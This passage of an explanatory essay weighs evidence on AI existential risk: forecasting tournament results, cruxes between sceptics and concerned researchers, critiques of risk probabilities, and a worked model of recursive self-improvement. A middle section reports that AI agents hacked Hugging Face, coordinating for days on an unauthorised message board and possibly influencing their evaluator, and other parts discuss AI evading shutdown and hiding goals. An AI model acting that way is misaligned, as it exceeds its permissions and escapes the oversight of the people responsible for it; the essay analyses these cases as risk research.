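| Its score on MMLU, questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
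| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress. The superforecasters had predicted the Olympiad gold for 2035 and the experts for 2030. But the experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same improvement in language models probably caused all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65, would repeat the shared-cause mistake and overstate the evidence that the experts understood AI better.

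The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were also further from the actual amount. Expecting fast change helped forecasters predict AI progress but led to larger errors on green technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

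This record does not help readers choose between 3% and 0.38%, because the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about any of the long-term risks. Forecasting accurately over three years may be a different skill from judging risk over the rest of the century. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

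Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more than once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated the scores. By the second year the experts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

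### Forecasts that were too fast

Other forecasters overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027* describes in detail how AI might develop from 2025 to the end of 2027, with figures that anyone can compare with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) calculated that progress on those figures had reached roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. AI Futures Project was assessing its own forecast, but the result was unfavorable to it.

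*2025 in AI predictions* collects several more. Elon Musk expected AI in 2025 to be "smarter than any single human", which the list marks as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The list marks this prediction as false, but one miss at 60% is only mild evidence against a forecaster, since 40% of such forecasts should fail.

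So AI is moving faster than the tournament's forecasters expected, but not faster than *AI 2027* predicted. The same year of progress could show that an alarmed writer predicted too much and a sceptic far too little. Readers can check this only if the sceptic has also made a dated forecast.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts, among other things, that AI still won't be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027 and that "nothing particularly scary happens" beyond the hype-driven kind of scariness already present in 2025. Its author made the predictions public so that a later claim to have been right to doubt *AI 2027* would count. But people could easily disagree afterwards about whether something was "scary".

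### What would change each side's mind

The 11 sceptics in FRI's 2023 study were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. For eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts, argued online and held one-to-one calls in which each summarised the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main task was to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030.

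The median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates, but three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after GPT-4 came out, so those three were responding to events more than to the sceptics.

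These figures cover a narrower kind of disaster than the one in Carlsmith's argument. They include only human extinction or a collapse of humanity's population or economy lasting at least a million years, so a future in which AI systems ruled over billions of living humans would not count. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of people before 2100, the groups were still far apart. The sceptics' median was 1%, about ten times their earlier figure, and the other group's was 32%.

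The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The table gives the median answers to six of the questions they chose. The second and fourth columns show how likely each group thought the event was, and the third and fifth show what their estimate of the risk would be if it happened.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
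|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| People who have thought carefully about alignment mostly agree on a theoretical solution | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
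| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

A theoretical solution to alignment would almost end the concerned group's worry and make no difference to the sceptics. Economic growth, which people often bring up in this debate, would change neither group's view. Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This may be sensible, since such people would presumably have a reason, but it is of little use to an outsider who wants evidence about AI.

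The question about copying and shutdown was among the best cruxes for bringing the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that answering it would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Part of the reason is that someone whose credence is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later rise to 1%, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The two groups also disagree about timing, and a question that resolves in 2030 can do little to settle whether something will take twenty years or four hundred. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (88% for the concerned and 90% for the sceptics). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the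 future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, their estimates of a very bad outcome from AI were 40% and 30%.

So the sceptics can't have been relying only on an expectation of slow progress, and their underestimates of benchmark scores don't show that they were wrong about the risk. They also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

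A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that if a long argument about the future fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, this is an extremely strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. Such a failure is certainly some evidence, but it would be stronger evidence if forecasting records had turned out to predict anything about long-term risk.

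Each group could list most of the other's best arguments, so ignorance of the other side's case was not the main problem. Another commenter noticed one gap. The concerned group's own list began with the point that survival requires many things to go right, but even after 80 hours of work, the sceptics left this out when they summarised the concerned position. They did argue, in their own case, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about this same choice of framing.

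### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by acting on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why the agents had done it.

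The incident bears on several earlier claims. It is evidence against the view that AI systems are tools that do only what their operators intend. It also counts against the assumption that a company would notice dangerous behaviour and stop it at once, since the attack went on for days. But it fits the hope that weaker systems will misbehave visibly before any system is strong enough to do permanent damage. Bentham's Bulldog had expected something like this, and his 2.6% estimate depended partly on people reacting to it.

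The incident may also be a small example of instrumental convergence. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator helped them do so. If that is right, the incident shows that a system can adopt harmful sub-goals without a lasting wish for power. That would make the alarmed argument's account of sub-goals more plausible, but it wouldn't show that an AI system would pursue power across tasks and over years.

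One of the investigators, who wrote the post, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last one. The attack itself supports the first claim. The second is a forecast, and one incident provides little evidence about whether there will be another warning.

This attack is a long way from human extinction. The basic argument requires AI systems to gain enough power to control most of the future and to keep that power despite human resistance. These agents broke into a company's systems, and people were able to investigate afterwards. Hacking a website is also not enough to meet the conditions of FRI's question, which requires testers to conclude that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

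How worrying the incident is also depends on its cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents actively deceived people, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the root cause. If ordinary training tends to produce the behaviour, there is reason to worry about every system trained that way, rather than just one badly designed training run. METR acknowledges that such a full investigation could take weeks or months.

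Suppose a reader starts with Carlsmith's original figures and thinks such an incident was three times as likely if safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones as it would be if they aren't. Carlsmith's 40% for that premise would rise to 67%, and the overall risk from 5.1% to 8.6%. But the incident might also make people better at containing later failures. If that lowered the chance that serious damage grows into a permanent loss of control from Carlsmith's 40% to 25%, the overall risk would fall back to 5.4%. The factor of three and the 25% are invented, but a reader could similarly take the incident seriously and still end up with about the same estimate as before. How companies and governments respond to such incidents is therefore as useful to watch as the incidents themselves.

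### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to a calculation like that, at least as a guide for governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they accept that existential risks are always somewhat speculative, because concrete evidence may come too late. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, and don't worry much about risks such as alien invasion. In the essay's subtitle, they write that speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, summarises part of their case as the claim that forecasts of distant, unique or rare events should not inform policy unless they concern a purely physical system. By that standard, governments could use a forecast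 of an asteroid's orbit but not one of how AI companies will behave.

In FRI's study, the 11 sceptics' initial estimates ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%. The highest was 30 million times the lowest, even though FRI had chosen these people because they broadly agreed, and most had excellent forecasting records. Past data can't narrow the range much. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far, if anyone managed it, would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that estimate would apply to current AI and not to the future systems that people are worried about.

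One reply is that nobody can avoid forecasting. The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run FRI's tournament, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that congressional hearings and workshops on AI already assume the risk is big enough to matter, usually without anyone saying what they believe. Writing the number down lets other people challenge it, which is a good reason for participants in a debate to state their credences. But it doesn't make the number reliable, and a figure like 5.1% can be mistaken for a measurement when it is quoted without its explanation.

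*A case for nuanced risk assessment* also argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because anyone can track who makes accurate predictions about AI progress. This works for questions about the next few years. It would help with forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100 only if accuracy on short-term questions predicted accuracy on long-term ones, and the tournament has so far produced no evidence that it does.

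In the most damaging reply to AI as Normal Technology, a reader asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictive policies. The reader quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that such policies are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). The second claim is itself a forecast about a rare event in a system that is not purely physical. If such forecasts are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, they also can't show that restrictions would increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case when they recommend policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. The reader accepts those policies, but they may not be enough if the risk is large.

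One could keep the numbers and also report how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* explains this with a die. You know that one side has a star and that two sides don't, and you haven't seen the other three. So at least one side has a star, and at most four do. CSET would report both 1/6 ("belief") and 4/6 ("plausibility"), whereas a single probability would hide the difference between them.

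A range like that can still settle a decision if the precaution's threshold lies outside it. But if a reader puts the risk between 0.1% and 20%, the 1% threshold for the $1 billion precaution lies inside the range, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates can't settle the matter. Anyone who cites the difference between 5.1% and 5.4% as a reason for a policy is claiming far more precision than they have. But the risk isn't necessarily low just because the estimates are unreliable, so the objection doesn't support treating it as zero.

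### Versions that nothing could contradict

Some versions of each side's view fit whatever happens. Someone alarmed about AI may say that a system's bad behaviour in a test shows that it is dangerous, and that good behaviour shows it has learned to hide the danger. A sceptic may attribute every success to imitation and every incident to careless humans.

Under the rules of probability, the possible results of a test can't all move your credence in the same direction. Your credence now must equal the average of the credences you might have after the test, weighted by how likely you think each result is. Suppose you put the risk at 20%, think a model has an even chance of misbehaving in a test, and would go up to 30% if it did. You then have to go down to 10% if it behaves well. Someone who would become more worried either way should already be more worried before the test. Likewise, a sceptic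 who would be reassured by either result isn't using the test as evidence.

Good and bad test results needn't change an estimate of risk by the same amount. Models sometimes recognise tests, so an alarmed person can reasonably treat good behaviour as only weak evidence of safety and drop from 20% to 19%. If they gave misbehaviour a 5% chance, they can rise from 20% to 39% if it happens instead. But if misbehaviour would raise their estimate, good behaviour has to lower it at least slightly.

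Asking "What would you expect to see by 2028 if you were wrong?" often exposes the problem. Another sign is a key word that nobody can grade. On the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a reader commented that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes properly wrong, so for now "aligned" is "a claim, not a measurement". Claims like these can usually be rewritten, as in the following examples, which are only illustrations:

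| Ungradable version | Version that could fail |
|---|---|
| "AI systems will hide their real goals" | By the end of 2028, independent testers will miss most of the hidden goals that other researchers have deliberately trained into models |
| "AI doesn't really understand anything" | By the end of 2028, no AI system will have run a small company for a year without human help |
| "Nothing scary will happen" | By the end of 2027, no AI system acting without instructions will have caused more than $1 billion of damage |

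A moving deadline is harder to judge. Forecasters should change their dates in response to evidence. *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast, and its writers published the figure that showed this. Changing the date becomes suspicious when someone does it repeatedly without any change in confidence. The same goes for a sceptic who names something that AI will never do and, once AI has done it, names something else just as confidently.

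Some claims can't be usefully tested for years, even if they are worded carefully. They may still be true, because a theory about machines far more advanced than today's can predict little about 2028. But anyone who argues for this reason that an uneventful year isn't evidence against the theory can't then cite a dramatic year as proof of it.

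## Worked example: could AI systems that do AI research cause runaway progress?

Many arguments for AI catastrophe assume that AI systems will take over AI research and that this will cause runaway progress. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes his 1965 version, in which he argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

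Most people hear a shorter version of the argument, "AI builds better AI, so it runs away", or an equally short dismissal, "Nothing grows for ever". Researchers argue about the same question with differential equations, so the claim is a good one for trying out the whole procedure, from checking one's own understanding to looking for predictions.

### Explaining it from memory

Someone who accepts the short version and tries to write out the mechanism will probably list three steps: an AI system does research, the research leads to a better system, and the better system does more research. Each step is plausible, but together they don't imply that progress speeds up.

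The gap is easier to see if we apply the same three steps to the chip industry, where engineers have long used computers to design better chips. Yet *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research. Good ideas get harder to find, and better tools haven't made up for it. A defender can answer that chips never replaced the engineers, whereas AI might. That is a real difference, but the defender still has to show that the extra help would outweigh the growing difficulty.

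The argument for runaway progress doesn't require endless growth, so it is compatible with the well-established principle that "nothing grows for ever". Bacteria in a wound eventually stop multiplying, but the patient may die first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone working in this field expects AI to become infinitely capable. Growth would level off somewhere, but nobody would be reassured if that happened at a thousand times today's level.

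### What people mean by an explosion

In a note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's team say the term "recursive self-improvement" has caused a lot of confusion. Some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI development, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for development without human help.

News reports can shift from the weak meaning to the strong one. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines the singularity as the moment machines "begin accelerating their own evolution". It then says that, if industry leaders are right, this may be the start of a change faster than humanity can understand or control. A coding assistant that saves its developers an hour a day arguably meets the definition, but it does not establish that change will be that fast.

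The term "intelligence explosion" is no clearer. One definition comes from a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, summarised in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Another comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers.

| Source | What "intelligence explosion" means |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI capabilities become infinite in a finite time |
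| Chan, Hinton, Bengio and others | Years of AI progress happen in months or less |
| AI Impacts' survey | Technological progress becomes over ten times faster in under five years, because AI automates most research |

Someone could reject the first of these as impossible and think the other two likely. Cunningham and colleagues mostly avoid the phrase. They ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", which is specific enough to argue about because it means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no more people or chips.

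### The missing premise

With that as the conclusion, the argument needs four premises:

1. AI systems will be able to do AI research about as well as people.
2. Better AI systems do more research in a given time.
3. More research produces better AI systems.
4. Each improvement speeds up research by more than the next improvement grows in difficulty.

Good's argument and the short version both leave out the fourth. A small model shows what it involves. Let "performance" mean how much research work AI systems can do per day on a fixed set of chips. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of the total research done so far yields *r* doublings of performance. Then:

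1. To double performance, the total amount of research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling needs the same factor again, starting from a larger total, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one.
3. AI systems now work twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

(The systems also speed up during each doubling, but they do so in the same proportion every time, so the ratio stays the same.)

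Suppose researchers have done 100 units of work so far. If *r* is 1, the next doubling needs another 100 units, the one after needs 200, and the one after that needs 400. Since the AI doubles its speed each time, each doubling takes equally long. If *r* is 0.8, the first doubling needs 138 units and the second needs 328. The second takes 19% longer because it needs 2.38 times as much work and the AI is only twice as fast.

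If *q* is the ratio between one doubling's duration and the last, ten doublings take 1 + q + q² + … + q⁹ times as long as the first:

| | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New research needed, compared with the previous doubling | 1.74 times | 2 times | 2.38 times |
| Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | 0.87 times | the same | 1.19 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling, if the first takes 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 4.8 |
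| Total for ten doublings | 5.8 | 10 | 24.6 |

Ten doublings multiply performance by 1,024. If the first took six months, all ten would take about 2.9 years, 5 years or 12.3 years.

When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* is 1.25, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within 7.7 times the length of the first. No real system can double infinitely many times, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

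Both short versions are incomplete. AI can build better AI without progress speeding up, because *r* may be below 1. But progress that keeps slowing can still be enormous, since even the slowest column shows a thousandfold gain in about twelve years.

Readers of the technical literature should check what each letter stands for. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also uses *r*, but for the exponent on performance in the equation for performance growth. A value of 1.2 there corresponds to 1.25 here. The two are easy to confuse because both have a threshold of 1.

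The essay also points out that models like this one describe an explosion of efficiency or labour, not intelligence. A thousandfold gain means a thousand times as many AI researchers of the same ability. The essay treats this as a lower bound, because those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### What the small model leaves out

The model assumes that doubling performance also doubles the speed of research, but the speed may rise by less if research depends on other things too. If each doubling of performance multiplies research speed by 2^s, with *s* below 1, then each doubling takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the last, and progress speeds up only if *r* × *s* is greater than 1. With *r* at 1.25, the original model gives runaway progress, but if *s* is 0.7, the product is 0.875 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last.

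Limited computing power is one reason *s* could be low. Researchers test ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research went on experiments rather than final training runs. A thousand times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. But more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their findings were inconclusive.

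Some improvements may also work only on bigger computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better methods had raised training efficiency by 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If that pattern is inherent to AI training, better methods would stop helping until someone bought more chips. But it could instead reflect what researchers chose to look for. Companies kept buying chips, so methods suited to larger computers were worth finding.

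Slow experiments set a different kind of limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time each cycle of AI improvement takes falls rapidly towards zero. Suppose *r* is 1.25, the first doubling takes six months, and nobody can design, train and test a new system in less than two months. The cycle would reach that two-month minimum by the ninth doubling. If each cycle still produced one doubling, progress would then continue at a steady 64-fold a year.

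Tasks that AI can't do also limit how much it can speed up research. If people have to do 20% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes at most five times faster. A similar limit applies to the things that AI improves. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, and making it a hundred times cheaper cuts the total to $50.5 million. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve makes up most of the cost.

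AI might also find only the easier improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, since people often say such agents take only the low-hanging fruit. The disagreement is then about whether later agents can find harder improvements before the easier ones run out.

One omission works in the opposite direction. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which lead to better AI. This loop is slower than a software-only loop, but it could continue after that one stalled.

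### What AI systems already do in AI research

AI companies' own reports suggest that AI is doing a fast-growing share of their research. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

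Anthropic measured itself, and it notes in its account of the index that its own models made the ratings. Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't measure speed. If AI instantly did 26% of the work that people would otherwise have done, the rest would still take 74% of the original time, so the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because people also use AI for the other 74%, or lower, if AI mostly does extra work that nobody would otherwise have done.

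Cunningham and colleagues collect other measures, each with a similar weakness:

| Finding | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive | They were guessing, and Cunningham's team thinks the figure is very likely too high |
| Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times | They were guessing too, though not only about their own employer's product |
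| Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | More code isn't the same as more progress |
| Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, against 50% for models from 2025 | Anthropic ran the comparison, and choosing well is only part of research |
| The share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months | This measures spending, and the share may have started out tiny |

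An outside test by METR gave a less impressive result. It used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, mostly because so many ideas failed. It then gave six AI models a version that people had already heavily optimised and let them spend up to $10,000 on improving it, but they made only small contributions.

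That task is unusually hard for a newcomer because others have already found the easy improvements. It is also fairly similar to the situation in the fourth premise, which is about whether AI can keep finding improvements after the obvious ones. But it involved one small model with one goal, so it provides little evidence about research in general.

### Putting numbers into the model

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities to get the same *r* × *s* as in the small model. They measure performance by training efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability.

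The first quantity, *r*, is estimated by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, measured in staff and chips, which gives ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

The other two make up *s*. Greater efficiency raises a system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. Each point speeds up research by a percentage that nobody has measured properly. If *r* is 1, acceleration sustains itself when that percentage is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

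The team makes a rough estimate by comparing two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. A model released since scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff report a fourfold gain. Since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4, each point corresponds to a gain of about 9%. That makes *s* about 0.6 (6.5 × 0.09), so doubling efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as fast. The next doubling needs twice as much research, so it takes a third longer. The team concludes that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening.

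This result describes what AI's help would achieve if companies stopped adding people and chips. Companies have been roughly tripling both each year, so the result doesn't mean that AI progress is about to slow down.

The technical paper is not overcomplicated by this test. A reader needs *r*, *s* and the shortest possible cycle to follow the dispute, and dropping any of them changes the answer. The section on matrices and eigenvalues covers the separate question of whether AI's earnings could keep the loop going. The derivations are in boxes meant "for interested readers only", and readers who skip them lose very little.

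### How easily the answer changes

The authors who wrote METR's note call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". A reader can see why by replacing one input. The paper lists several estimates of how fast better methods raise efficiency. Besides Gundlach's, they include one by Anson Ho and colleagues from 2024, one by Whitfill and colleagues from 2025, and a newer one by Ho alone. Only the row for the 2024 estimate below is the paper's own calculation. The others keep everything else the same and substitute a different growth rate:

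| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Implied *r* | Gain per ECI point needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

On the last row, the team's estimate of 9% would be above the threshold, which would reverse the conclusion. But that row may well overstate *r*. Some of these estimates cover only the first stage of training, while others cover the whole process. And if efficiency really has grown tenfold a year, research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would lower *r*.

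The 9% is also an average over the whole period. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 20% in total, each of the last eight must have added about 16% to produce the fourfold gain, which is roughly the threshold. If staff overstated the gain, the 9% and 16% would both be lower. Engineering is only part of research, so even a real fourfold gain for engineers would speed up research by less than that.

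The calculation therefore gives some reassurance about the recent past and very little about 2028. It needs the same allowance for error as any argument that few people have checked. Suppose a reader thinks self-sustaining acceleration by 2030 has a 10% chance if the team's approach is sound and a 30% chance if it isn't, and thinks the approach is as likely to be sound as not. The overall chance is then 20%. The three inputs are guesses, but a reader who took "not currently strong enough" as a no would be leaving out the possibility that the approach is unsound.

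### Do the experts disagree?

The two September papers are compatible, though a journalist could easily present them as opposites. Chan, Hinton, Bengio and the others warn that automation could set off an explosion in the next few years, while Cunningham's team finds that the feedback is currently too weak to cause one.

GovAI's summary says preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome frictions such as diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), relaying Axios, reports that the authors acknowledge limited hardware, incomplete automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Readers who see only the summary may think the authors are more certain than they are.

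The two papers also aren't independent evidence. Chan and the economist Anton Korinek, who both helped write the warning, commented on a draft of Cunningham's paper, and both papers rely on figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. If those companies overstate how much AI helps them, both papers share the error.

The people who wrote the warning include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who signed in a personal capacity. The warning may also serve as advertising, but they ask governments to place auditors inside companies like theirs and to limit how fast capabilities advance, which would cost those companies a lot.

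Experts disagreed about how to read this kind of evidence before the recent figures appeared. At a CSET workshop in July 2025, some saw AI's growing use in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a "mundane extension of existing software tools". Another report that engineers use AI a lot would not have settled the disagreement, because both groups were looking at the same tools.

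### What would settle it

Faster progress alone would be weak evidence of runaway feedback, because higher spending could also cause it. A better test compares progress with what companies put in. If the feedback is strong, efficiency should grow faster as AI takes over more of the research, even if staff and chips grow at their usual rate. If bottlenecks dominate, the automated share of research could rise from 26% to 80% with little change in the rate of progress.

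Companies have most of the data needed to tell these apart. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, chips and data, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The warning calls for governments to require similar reports. This is an unusually good crux because worried and sceptical researchers want much the same numbers, most of which already exist.

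In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that "effective compute", which combines chips with the efficiency of software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. These forecasts are compatible because Clark's is about automation, the first premise, while the study's are about the rate of growth. Clark could be right even if the fourth premise were false and each successor took longer to build than the last.

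### What runaway progress would not show about catastrophe

Even if AI research accelerates by itself, it may not produce a system that is good at everything. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, calls the idea that general superintelligence arrives soon after AI research is automated "almost the default story of AI progress". He notes that companies have meanwhile turned from pursuing general intelligence to pursuing coding and AI research in particular. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in such narrow skills, where a computer can check the answers. That would be less dangerous than a general acceleration but not necessarily safe, because breaking into a computer system also has a clear measure of success.

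Speed does make several of the dangers worse. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that faster progress would probably help the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, and that larger jumps between systems would give society less chance to learn from the failures of moderately powerful ones. One misaligned system could also corrupt all its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

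These reasons all concern how much time people would have and how far a mistake could spread. None of them makes it more likely that the first system in the chain has dangerous goals, and that likelihood has a large effect on Carlsmith's estimate. Suppose runaway progress made his first two premises certain and, by leaving less time to react, raised the chance that serious damage grows into a permanent loss of control from 40% to 60%. His overall estimate would rise from 5.1% to about 15%. But if safe systems were also easier to build than he thought, so that his third premise had a 10% chance instead of 40%, the total would be only 3.7%, which is below his original estimate.

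Nor would proof that *r* × *s* will always stay below 1 refute Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't depend on a sudden leap.

AI researchers seem to have treated the two questions separately. The Future of Life Institute reports that 53% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey thought an intelligence explosion was at least as likely as not. But the same survey's median estimate for extinction or a similar disaster, mentioned earlier, was 5%.
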